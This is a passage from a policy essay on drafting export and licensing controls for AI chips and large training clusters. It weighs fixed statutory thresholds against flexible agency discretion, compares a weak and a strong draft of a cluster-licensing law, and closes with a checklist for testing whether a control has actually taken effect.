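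The January bill froze its chip thresholds for at least 24 months. After that, Commerce could change them only with the agreement of other agencies, 30 days' consultation with Congress and a finding of no harm to national security. The freeze prevents an administration from quietly loosening the control, but also from tightening it. If the same freeze had covered the October 2022 controls, BIS would have had to wait until at least October 2024 to close the gap that let Nvidia sell the A800, a year later than it did.

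The law can let the agency lower a limit by notice while allowing only Congress to raise it. A limit that can only fall would eventually cover universities and small firms that pose no danger, so it needs a floor. The sign that the limit has reached that floor is applications from organisations that nobody meant to cover.

### The case for leaving room

Khawam makes the best argument against fixing so much in advance. The arms sales law has lasted 50 years, through very different presidents and wars, because it sets a process and leaves the outcome open. A ban reflects the threat as legislators saw it in one year, and it can survive by inertia long after the reason for it has gone. Counting resolutions also understates what Congress achieved. Before formally notifying Congress of a sale, the State Department tells the relevant committees in confidence, and it generally waits if a senior member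 objects. This lets both sides back down without embarrassment, which a public vote doesn't allow.

Rigid dates also do damage. When the 1984 waste deadlines arrived, firms whose waste was both hazardous and radioactive had few lawful ways to treat or dispose of it. A federal court still upheld the strict reading because it found the statute left EPA no choice. Similarly, a rigid sourcing ban could leave an army unable to buy a part that only a banned supplier makes. Flexibility can also help a deadline hold, as the Pentagon's waiver for low-risk goods arguably did for Section 889.

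Buyers may also leave for good. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that strict controls push Chinese developers towards Huawei and make American firms lose the market. China's behaviour weakens that argument, since Beijing told its companies not to buy the H20 even after Washington allowed sales again. The argument is stronger for countries such as Malaysia or Brazil, where the government isn't pressing buyers to choose Chinese chips.

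These arguments favour flexible terms more than an easy exit. Waivers can help firms that can't comply, and an agency can correct a badly chosen limit, without one official having the power to switch off the whole control. Khawam's process also depends on the administration accepting Congress's role, and he doubts that the drafters could assume it would. In February 2025 the Trump administration went ahead with $8 billion in arms sales to Israel despite a committee's objection, and Congress had no remedy except another resolution.

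### One control, drafted twice

Suppose Congress wants to license the clusters that can train the largest models. A weak draft would require a licence to operate a large AI training cluster from 1 January 2028, direct the Secretary of Commerce to define "large" and issue rules within a year, and let the Secretary waive any requirement in the national interest.

The strong draft measures clusters in total processing performance (TPP), which BIS already uses. Its limit is 200 million TPP, or about 12,500 H100s, worth about $390 million at 2025 prices. Running at full speed, they would perform 1.25 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 operations in about 93 days. A smaller cluster could do the same work by running longer, so the right limit depends on the length of run that concerns the drafter.

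| Issue | Weak draft | Strong draft | Cause of delay removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing clusters | Need a licence on the first day | Report on the first day, need a licence from 1 July 2028 | Installed base |
| Meaning of "large" | Left to a rule | 200 million TPP under one owner, in the statute | Late rule, and most of the hidden supply chain |
| No answer from the department | Operating is illegal | A provisional licence after 60 days, valid for six months | Late rule |
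| Staff | No money | The act funds the licensing office for two years | Late money |
| Waivers | Any, for any length | One cluster, 180 days, one renewal, signed and published | Lobbying, in part |
| Suspension | Not mentioned | Ends after 30 days unless both houses approve | Traded away |
| Changes to the limit | Any, by rule | Falls to 20 million on 1 January 2029; only Congress may raise it | None, but a late start does less harm |

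The seventh cause, a missing substitute, hardly arises, because a developer doesn't need to buy anything in order to apply.

If the department has written nothing by 1 January 2028, the weak draft has no effect, because nobody knows which clusters count as large and there is no form to fill in, so operators carry on. Under the strong draft, owners of existing clusters still have to send in the facts listed in the statute, and anyone opening a new one can apply by letter. If the department doesn't respond, operators get six-month licences, which expire one at a time. Officials then face pressure case by case, whereas the weak draft would stop either the whole industry at once or nobody.

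An unwilling department could still let every application through by not responding. Congress could also amend any of these clauses by an ordinary vote, and a president could decline to enforce them. The strong draft is also harder to pass, since each clause gives somebody a reason to oppose it. A drafter who has to trade clauses for votes should give up coverage first, for example by starting at 400 million TPP, because the department can lower the limit later. The drafter should give up the vote on suspensions last, because Congress would need the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house, to restore it.

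### A year after the date

A control can formally start without changing anything. These questions test whether it has taken effect. If the answer to the first is "no", it has not, whatever the other answers are.

1. Is there a text in force that a company can break, with a penalty attached?
2. Has the agency refused, fined or stopped anyone? If every application has succeeded, either the firms prepared well or nobody is looking.
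3. What share of the intended purchases, chips or clusters is under a waiver or carve-out, and is that share falling?
4. How many waivers are on their second renewal?
5. Has anyone other than the companies checked their declarations?
6. Did firms change what they bought, built or rented before the date? Orders and construction plans are better evidence than statements.
7. Would the limit still catch the systems that worried legislators when they chose it?
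8. Who could end the control next month, and would they need anyone else's vote?
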